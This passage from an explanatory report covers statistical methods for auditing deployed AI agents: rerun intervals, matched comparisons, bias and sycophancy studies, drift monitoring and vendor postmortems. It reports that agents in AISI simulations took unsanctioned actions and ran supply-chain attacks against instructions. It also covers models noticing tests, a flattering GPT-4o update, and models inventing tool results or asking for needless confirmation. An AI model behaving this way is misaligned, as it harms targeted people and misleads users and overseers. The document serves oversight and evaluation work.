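| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% | 43% |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% | 10% |
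| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% | 75% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to about 6.8% | 49% or more |

No model in the table was known to have a rate close to 8.2 per cent, and a different mix of models would have given a different pooled figure. The exercise used two simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it could not solve the task within the rules.

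The intervals are probably too narrow as well. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. An unsanctioned action in one run could therefore make unsanctioned actions more likely in the next run, so 43 runs of Mythos 5 contain less information than 43 independent runs would.

The last row of the table uses a different rule, because the data contain no events. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *q* gives approximately

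q ≈ 3 / n

For the 44 clean runs, the upper limit on the true rate is 3/44, or 6.8 per cent. The true rate could be higher, but then a clean series of that length would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. If the shop reran B's request 300 times without the note and saw no escalations, the rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

The same rule applies to a perfect success record. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed another AISI exercise in all 12 of its runs. The rule gives an upper limit of 25 per cent for its failure rate, slightly above the exact figure of 22 per cent because there were so few runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never completed the exercise, but Mathur does not say how many attempts it had, so readers cannot calculate a limit on its success rate from his account.

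Showing that an event is very rare quickly becomes expensive. An evaluator needs 3,000 runs without the event to bring the limit down to one in 1,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per successful run, so 3,000 runs at that price would cost about $500,000. Rerunning a short refund request would cost the shop far less.

### When repetition is not possible

Both methods require the original model. If the provider has retired it, the shop can run B's context on the successor, but that tests only the successor. Outside investigators may also lack access to a model that its developer never released.

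Exact replay is usually impossible on hosted services, because the customer can't control the batch size or the hardware. Reruns remain possible only while the provider keeps the model and its hidden settings the same. Joshi and colleagues note that providers may change a model without changing its name. To help customers notice such changes, OpenAI has supplied a "fingerprint" of the system that produced each reply. If the fingerprint from B's request in June differs from the one the shop sees in September, the reruns may be sampling from a different distribution. The shop can't check this if it didn't save the June fingerprint.

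The environment may have changed too. After the July incident, AISI and GitHub removed the material the agents had left on GitHub, where programmers had received the malicious code. A new agent could not find the accounts that earlier agents had reused. No one would want to repeat the original conditions either, since real people were the targets.

AISI used simulation instead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack through other people's software in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. In July, Sol took unsanctioned action in 1 of 35 runs, but that figure counts any unsanctioned action and the later one counts only complete attacks, so they are not two estimates of the same rate.

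AISI described the main limitation as simulation awareness, meaning that a model may notice signs of a simulation and behave differently. More runs would narrow the interval around 29.2 per cent but would not correct any error this causes, because every run would use the same simulated world.

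## Changing one piece of context: matched comparison experiments

Rerunning customer B's request shows how often the agent reaches a given result from B's context, but not whether the stored note affects that rate. To test the note, the shop needs a matched comparison, in which it varies the note across many runs and keeps everything else it controls the same. The examples below use the version of the case in which both customers apply to pay in instalments, and the agent accepts A and refuses B.

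### Why one pair of runs proves little

The shop might start by running B's application once with the note and once without it. Suppose the note has no effect, and the agent refuses 12 per cent of such applications whatever the customer's history. The two runs disagree if either one ends in refusal and the other doesn't, which has a probability of

2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.21

The two runs would therefore differ in about one pair in five, and in half of those pairs the run with the note would be the one that ended in refusal. If the shop tested ten customers this way, it could expect about one apparent case of unfair treatment even though the note had no effect.

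Agreement between two runs is also weak evidence that the note had no effect. If the note doubled the refusal rate from 6 to 12 per cent, one run with the note and one without it would still agree 83 per cent of the time.

### A comparison with 200 runs in each arm

Suppose the shop runs the application 200 times with the note and 200 times without it, and gets 24 and 12 refusals. The rates are *p* = 0.12 and *q* = 0.06. With *n* runs in each arm, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference is

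(p − q) ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

The square root is 0.0285, which gives an interval of roughly 0.4 to 11.6 percentage points around the difference of 6. The note probably makes refusals more common, but the increase could be anything from trivial to serious.

The shop was also a little lucky to get an interval that excludes zero. If the true rates are 12 and 6 per cent, an experiment of this size has only about a 56 per cent chance of producing one. For an 80 per cent chance, the shop would need about 350 runs in each arm. It should also decide in advance which notes to test, because if it tested 40 notes that have no effect, it should expect about one to appear to raise the refusal rate by chance and about one to appear to lower it.

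The arms should alternate, so that a busy server or a model update affects both. Deleting the note also shortens the context, so it is useful to add an arm with a neutral note of similar length. *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models make decisions that suit a fictional character, includes a similar control. In it, 16 models answered 176 questions with either the character's own memories or another character's. Every model did better with the character's own memories, which shows that the content mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

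### Running the same condition twice

The interval above assumes that the runs are independent and that the arms differ only in the note. The shop can check this by adding a duplicate of either arm. Suppose it duplicates the arm without the note. If the two matching arms gave 12 and 15 refusals, chance would easily explain the gap, but if they gave 12 and 40, something other than the note must have changed.

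Audits of personalised web search used this control more than a decade ago. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues describe such an audit in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), which extends a 2013 conference paper. To test whether Google personalised results by gender, for example, they created one male account, one whose gender was "other" and two identical female accounts. All four sent the same queries at the same time. The differences between the two female accounts gave the noise floor, which came from sources such as Google's own experiments on its users.

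They also had 200 real Google users run 80 searches each, and sent every query from two fresh accounts at the same time. The users' results differed from those of the fresh accounts more often than the fresh accounts' results differed from each other. The group attributed 11.7 per cent of the results to personalisation based on this gap.

The group waited eleven minutes between queries because a search for "hawaii" affected the results of the next search if the two were within about ten minutes of each other. Memory can cause similar carryover, so the shop needs to restore B's memory store before every run. Otherwise the agent might store "credit refused" after one run and read it in the next.

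### Counting changed answers can hide an effect

Many audits report a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes when one detail changes. *Instability Floors* (2026), which examines fairness audits of clinical agents, warns that a flip rate within the noise floor is not evidence of no effect. In the shop's experiment, pairs with independent draws would disagree at a rate of

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = 16.56 per cent

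Two runs from the same arm would disagree 21.12 per cent of the time with the note and 11.28 per cent without it, or 16.20 per cent on average. Two runs from different arms would disagree 16.56 per cent of the time, only 0.36 points more, even though the note doubles the refusals. The gap is small because it equals (p − q)², the square of the difference between the refusal rates. The shop should therefore compare the refusal rates directly, which also shows the direction of the effect.

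Using the same seed for both runs in a pair removes some of the noise. Suppose one random draw decides each run, and the agent refuses if the draw is below 0.12 with the note or below 0.06 without it. The two runs then differ only when the draw falls between 0.06 and 0.12, which happens in 6 per cent of pairs. In this ideal case, 200 pairs would give an interval of about 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points instead of 0.4 to 11.6. The advantage shrinks if the model writes a long reasoning trace, because the two texts soon diverge and the same draws then apply to different choices. There is no advantage if the provider ignores the seed.

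### OpenAI's test of users' names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested whether six of the company's models answered users differently according to their names. The researchers took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers to each under different names, which suggested two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The name appeared in the context either as a stored memory or in custom instructions, a profile that the user writes.

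GPT-4o graded the answers in pairs. For gender, it judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would have to go to the woman. The researchers hid which name had produced which answer and had GPT-4o grade each pair twice, with the order swapped. In earlier trials, they had identified which answer belonged to which group, and GPT-4o labelled almost any difference as harmful.

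Random variation can also produce an apparent stereotype. Suppose a request for project ideas leads to engineering projects half the time and education projects the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the man would get engineering and the woman education, and in another quarter the reverse would happen. The group therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero here.

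The researchers checked the grader by comparing its scores with crowd workers' average ratings, using 50 pairs of answers for gender. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian-sounding and White-sounding names, 0.67 for Black-sounding names and 0.34 for Hispanic-sounding names. The gender results are therefore much more reliable than those for Hispanic-sounding names.

Across a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent for every model. But it was above 2 per cent when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, while the other models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. An overall average can hide this because in most chats the name has little chance to affect the response. In GPT-4o mini, the rate was roughly twice as high when names were stored as memories as when they were in custom instructions, so an audit of memory has to insert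 the detail the same way the live system does.

Outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same private chats, but the paper gives instructions for running a version with other prompts. The study's results are for models that OpenAI has since replaced.

### Name swaps in newer models

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations. They gave each model descriptions of patients in pain and changed only the patient's race and sex or a name suggesting them. They used six cases of their own and, for 14 of the models, another 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier study.

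None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, about 69 would have looked significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if no model treated any group differently. On the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. This is good evidence that identity had little effect on the ratings in this task. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because a smaller experiment with four models could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid.

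The configuration mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6 per cent of responses from one configuration and 93 per cent from another. Some of that spread may come from differences in provider, serving software or prompt format. If two patients receive different recommendations, a reviewer should check whether the same configuration produced both before looking at the patients' names.

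### How memory can make a model agree with the user

The effects of stored memory can be much larger. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked the model a question for which that belief suggests a wrong answer. The model saw the question alone, after the whole conversation, or with memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from it.

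The test has 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral ones. The table shows results for GPT-5.2, one of five models tested. Each figure is the percentage of questions on which the model switched to the user's wrong answer, out of those it had answered correctly without any history.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.3% | 1.0% |
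| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The rate for the question alone serves as a noise floor. It is above zero, presumably because repeated runs sometimes gave different answers. Memories of the conversation visibly affected answers to the science questions, although the whole conversation did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar pattern on moral questions, where its rate rose from 1.6 per cent with the whole conversation to 40.2 per cent with Mem0.

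Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, which can keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction, much as B's note left out the payment lookup. When the assistant criticised the mistaken belief instead of supporting it, the rate with Mem0 on moral questions barely changed, from 43.7 to 42.1 per cent. When the user also accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9 per cent. The wording that introduced the memories to the model also raised the rate. The group designed its conversations to mislead the model, so the figures don't show how often this happens to ordinary users.

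A change in the answer is not necessarily a fault. When the user's belief was correct, memories corrected 72 to 87 per cent of the moral answers that models had initially got wrong. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" only for cases where a memory dominates an answer that it should not have determined. The shop likewise has to decide whether B's billing history should count in a credit decision, because comparing refusal rates cannot settle that question.

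### Tests with real conversation histories

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversation histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest any wrongdoing.

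The models answered without context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile that software had condensed from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
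| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, so this arm differed from the baseline in two ways. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the student. An arm with the instruction and an empty profile would help separate their effects.

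The study controlled for context length by using unrelated, artificial conversations of the same length as the real ones. These raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so much of the effect of real conversations on these two models may have had nothing to do with the user. The Llama figures are less certain because the researchers had to exclude 38 per cent of the real conversation histories after they led that model to produce nonsense.

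GPT-4o judged these answers and agreed with the majority of three human raters on 81.5 per cent of a sample of 300. A judge can introduce bias if it is given context that the model did not have. *PersistBench* (2026) compared answers with and without memories on 200 items and found that about 30 per cent of the answers without memories still counted as failures. Its judge was given the memories in both cases, so it may have marked some answers as echoing a belief that the model had never received.

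### When the changed detail carries other information

A name can suggest age, class or religion as well as gender or race, so when a model responds differently to two names, gender or race may not be the reason. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts and three models. The prompts asked for health, salary or legal advice, and used a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label to signal that the user was Black or White.

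The group measured how much each signal changed the answer to each prompt. The patterns of change had an average correlation of about 0.66 when different types of signal indicated the same race, compared with about 0.98 when the same type of signal indicated different races. The type of signal therefore influenced the pattern more than the race it indicated.

A high correlation doesn't rule out bias, because it would stay high even if every answer to Black users were worse by the same amount. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested that the model favoured Black users and others suggested the opposite.

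They recommend using several signals for each group. Young and Matthews used both labels and names, with several names per group. The shop could try different notes about B, such as "customer disputes charges often", "customer reported two duplicate charges, both confirmed" and "customer prefers evening deliveries". If only the first note raises the refusal rate, its wording is a more likely cause than B's billing history.

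The note's position in the context also matters. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that personal details had more effect in the user's message than in the system prompt, though it cites other research that found more bias with the system prompt. The safest course is to leave the note where the software put it in June.

### Combinations of details and missing history

The note might matter only for large orders, or only for customers with a short history. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of hiring software, found no overall difference in scores between names, but reported examples that suggest differences for some combinations of model and job.

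A tester can look for effects that depend on a combination of details by testing every combination. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) combined two ages, two genders and two nationalities to give eight versions of each prompt. The number of runs grows quickly as details are added. Ten details with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and running each one 200 times would take 204,800 runs.

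The effect can also depend on the type of request. *ConMem* (2026), a method for deciding which memories to keep, compares answers with and without a memory on three requests: one where the memory is relevant, one where it is irrelevant, and one where a change in circumstances should limit its use. For B's note, these could be a billing question, a report of a damaged parcel, and a request made after staff corrected the record.

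Another weakness is that invented accounts lack a real user's history. Hannák and colleagues gave test accounts artificial search and browsing histories, but only being logged in and the IP address produced measurable personalisation. Real users in their study received noticeably personalised results, although most of the differences on Google appeared to reflect location. Jain and colleagues avoided the problem by using real conversations, which limited them to a small sample.

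Both problems are much smaller when the shop is investigating a single complaint. If it kept the full context, it already has B's real history and the one combination of details that matters. But the result may not apply to other customers.

### When a model recognises the test

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models almost always identified audits whose purpose was obvious. They returned a tie whenever the applications were otherwise identical, whether the difference was race or a hobby. Such ties are poor evidence about a live system, which rarely compares two identical applicants.

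The form of the question mattered too. An earlier benchmark found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran also found an advantage in ratings, about half as large as the benchmark reported, but no comparable penalty in hiring rankings. Models also favoured whichever candidate was listed first, and this effect was as large as any effect of the names.

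One response is to use less obvious signals. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most models' answers shifted less in a demographic group's favour when a name suggested the group than when a label stated it. This is consistent with explicit labels making models answer more cautiously, but it could also be because a name is a weaker signal of group membership.

The shop can avoid much of the difficulty by running B's real application and showing the model only one version at a time, so that neither version contains an obvious sign of a test.

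### From an average effect to one refusal

Even a perfect experiment leaves some doubt about the refusal B actually received. With refusal rates of exactly 12 and 6 per cent, at least half of the refusals with the note would not have occurred without it:

(p − q) / p = (0.12 − 0.06) / 0.12 = 0.5

The share could be as high as 100 per cent if the note also prevents some refusals. These rates alone can't show where the share lies between 50 and 100 per cent, or whether the note caused B's refusal.

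If the shop recorded B's seed and can control the numerical routines, it could rerun the application with the same random draws and without the note. This seems to answer the question directly, but the answer can depend on an arbitrary detail of the decoder. Suppose a single draw chooses between three outcomes:

| Outcome | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 80% | 90% |
| Refuse | 12% | 6% |
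| Pass to staff | 8% | 4% |

If the decoder places "refuse" first on the line from 0 to 1, "refuse" covers 0 to 0.12 with the note and 0 to 0.06 without it, so removing the note changes half of the refusals. If the decoder places "approve" first and "refuse" second, "refuse" covers 0.80 to 0.92 with the note and 0.90 to 0.96 without it. Removing the note then changes five of every six refusals, although the probabilities are the same. The shop can therefore report what its own decoder would have done with B's draw, but a different and equally valid decoder might have given B a different answer.

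## Watching deployed systems over time

The shop's comparison measures how the agent behaved during the tests, but the agent may have been different when it refused customer B in June. Drift is a change over time in how a system behaves on comparable inputs. An operator can look for it with fixed probes, statistics on live traffic, or comparisons between groups of users during a staged release.

### How operators measure drift

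A fixed probe is an input that the operator repeats on a schedule. The shop could save 50 refund requests with their full contexts and recorded tool results, run each one ten times every Monday, and plot the share of runs that end in escalation. Because the inputs never change, a shift well above the noise floor must come from the model, its settings or the servers. Probes miss faults that depend on conditions they don't reproduce, such as a very long session, a memory entry written last week, or a server that handles only a few requests.

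Statistics on live traffic cover those conditions, but the mix of requests also changes. Suppose the agent escalates 20 per cent of damage claims and 5 per cent of everything else. If damage claims rise from a third of requests to half after a change of courier, the overall rate rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent, although the agent treats every request as it did before. The shop can avoid mistaking this for a change in the agent by calculating a separate rate for each type of request. It will still miss a change that makes the agent harsher towards some customers and more lenient towards others who make the same type of request, because the two effects cancel out.

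In a staged release, the shop gives the new version to a random 5 per cent of customers and keeps the rest on the old one. Other changes, such as a new courier, affect both groups, so a difference between them comes from the new version or from chance. The comparison does not detect the effect of a change that reaches both groups, such as an update by the model's provider. It also misses slow effects, such as memories that build up over months, and outcomes that nobody measures.

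### Probing a model from outside

Outsiders can run probes too, but the scoring can mislead them. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT the same tasks and reported large changes, including a sharp fall in the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted. Critics replied that the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, so the lower score did not show a loss of ability. The change still affected anyone whose software ran the code directly.

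That study compared versions that OpenAI had openly released as different. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes that nobody had announced. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a single letter, "x", to model services at 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model). They asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They then compared the averages in two adjacent windows of 24 responses:

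S = (1/n) Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

Here *a*(*i*) and *b*(*i*) are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later window, and *n* is the number of tokens. Because these values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, the group flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay fixed. When the group asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The 37 are therefore statistical shifts, not confirmed updates, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. In one case the decoded text changed but the probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer,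 the software that converts between text and tokens.

Only 23 per cent of the endpoints the group could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without them. The method searches for one-token prompts to which a model gives varying answers even at temperature zero, because the answers' scores are nearly tied. A tiny change in the scores can break the tie, after which the model gives the same answer every time.

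Once a day, the group sent each of 53 endpoints up to five of these prompts, three times each. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives three identical answers to a given prompt a quarter of the time, but it does so for all five prompts only about once in 1,000 days. In 23 days, the group found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

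Hourly monitoring of this kind would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year, so the shop could easily afford to watch its own supplier. An alert would be a good reason to rerun the refund probes, but it would not be evidence that refund decisions had changed, because a one-token prompt has nothing to do with refunds.

The absence of an alert is weak evidence too. If a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests at random, 15 probes a day will trigger it about once every eight days, and a rule designed to detect lasting shifts will not flag it.

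### Three server faults at Anthropic

A fault of that size occurred in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes it and two others that made the company's Claude models give worse answers.

On 5 August, Anthropic's software began sending some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for contexts of up to a million tokens. This affected about 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across servers raised the share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August.

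On 25 August, a separate configuration error affected servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

At about the same time, Anthropic released new code for choosing tokens, which exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. A fast routine for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers removed the workaround, thinking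 they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed the fault in the model Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

Users had contradictory experiences partly because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 100 users send 20 messages each and the software misroutes 16 per cent of them. If the errors fall at random, nearly everyone gets about three bad answers. If the routing is perfectly sticky, the same error rate gives 16 people nothing but bad answers, while the other 84 see no problem. The real routing was somewhere in between, and about 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

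Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and deploys to a small group first. The evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token may not change the final score. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, and the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routine change made that day.

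Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. This protected users but kept the engineers from seeing the failures they needed to reproduce. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

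A customer's own log would not have revealed the routing fault. If B's request had gone to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, the shop would have recorded the right model name, prompt and settings. A reviewer could use the published figure to estimate the chance of misrouting at about 16 per cent, or higher if an earlier message in the session had also received a strange answer. Only Anthropic's routing records, if it still had them, could show whether the request was misrouted.

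The date of a review can also affect its findings. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company added Opus 3 to its list of affected models on 12 September. A reviewer who checked the log a day earlier might have wrongly ruled out a server fault as the cause of a decision by Opus 3.

### Three product changes in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code began to complain again in March 2026. By 14 April the business press had covered the complaints (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Nine days later Anthropic published its explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

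This time the causes were in the product around the model. The product has a reasoning effort setting, which controls how long the model works on a problem. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered the default from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. The company explained the change in the product, but most users kept the new default, and many found the agent less capable. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

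On 26 March, it released a change meant to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning from the context once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning on every later turn as well, so the model no longer had the text explaining its earlier edits and tool calls. Users saw the agent repeat itself and choose odd tools.

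The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop in one evaluation out of many could be chance, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

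The two sets of faults call for different records. In 2025, identical requests could get different answers depending on which server handled them, and customers could not see which one did. In 2026, the requests themselves were different. A log of each call's effort setting, system prompt version and full context would have shown all three changes, but not how much harm they did. Outside tests of Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to call the models directly, would have found nothing, because the changes did not affect the API.

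Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to release changes that might reduce quality gradually. It will also have more staff use the same version of the program as the public. This addresses a weakness that extra testing would not, since the staff's version had helped hide the bug.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

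On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then its main model in ChatGPT. The company had received a warning before the release and overrode it. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before releasing the new version. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The small number of users in a comparison test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about its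 tone and style. OpenAI gave the users' positive response more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

The comparison with users was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage patterns. People often approve of flattery, so a more flattering model can score better on all of these. The update had also added users' ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Both training and testing could therefore favor flattery, and a larger test with the same measures would have had the same flaw.

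The testers' warning is easier to interpret in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to judge how much weight their vague doubt deserved. A short test using conversations in which a user proposes something foolish would have been an easy way to check whether the doubt was justified.

On the evening of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, users had talked to the old model, the new model and the new model with a revised prompt, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle. It also admits that its release notes contained too little detail. To review a conversation from that week, a reviewer would need its exact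 time and OpenAI's internal record of which version was running.

OpenAI said afterwards that behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, could block a release even if the evidence was qualitative and the user comparison looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations.

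### Forecasting behaviour from past conversations

An evaluation built from real traffic can cover situations that test designers would not think of. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Software samples recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checks real replies so that the researchers can compare the forecast with what happened. The misalignment categories are slightly refined from those in a December 2025 post on production evaluations by three members of the group.

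OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for something that happens 10 times in 100,000 replies would typically be about 15 or 7. Some errors were much larger. The table shows the forecasts for GPT-5.4 that did best and worst compared with assuming that the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.2, would continue. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

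| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method predicted that the rates of the last two behaviours would fall, but both rose. The browser forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The method beat the simple assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

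The forecasts were more accurate when rates changed a lot. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts got the direction right in 12 of them, while OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got it right in 7. This is useful because developers mainly want warning of large changes. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so a developer can't pick out the forecasts that are likely to be good.

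The GPT-5.4 figures also come from forecasts revised after the model's release. Williams and colleagues registered their first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced it on 20 April after improving the simulation. They state that none of them had looked at the real results by then. That guards against fitting the forecasts to the outcome, but a company deciding in March whether to release the model would have had only the earlier, less accurate set.

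To find the source of the errors, the group had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. In this test, a perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but the simulated rates often differed. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real computing environments, and less from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

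Simulation is harder for agents because their tools act on the outside world. In a test with 120,000 transcripts from OpenAI's internal coding agents, another model simulated the tool results. A judge model that tried to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs was wrong 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator also had the original transcript, a copy of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some services, the judge was wrong 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

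Using real conversations also reduces the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of runs from each group of conventional tests.

The group tracked weekly rates for the three earlier models and found that, in a typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may partly explain this.

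The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. The ChatGPT sample also excluded business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files, so the published rates would not apply to an agent like the shop's. The shop could still use the method by having a new model continue last month's refund conversations with recorded or simulated tool results. It could then see a rise in escalations before any customer used the new version.

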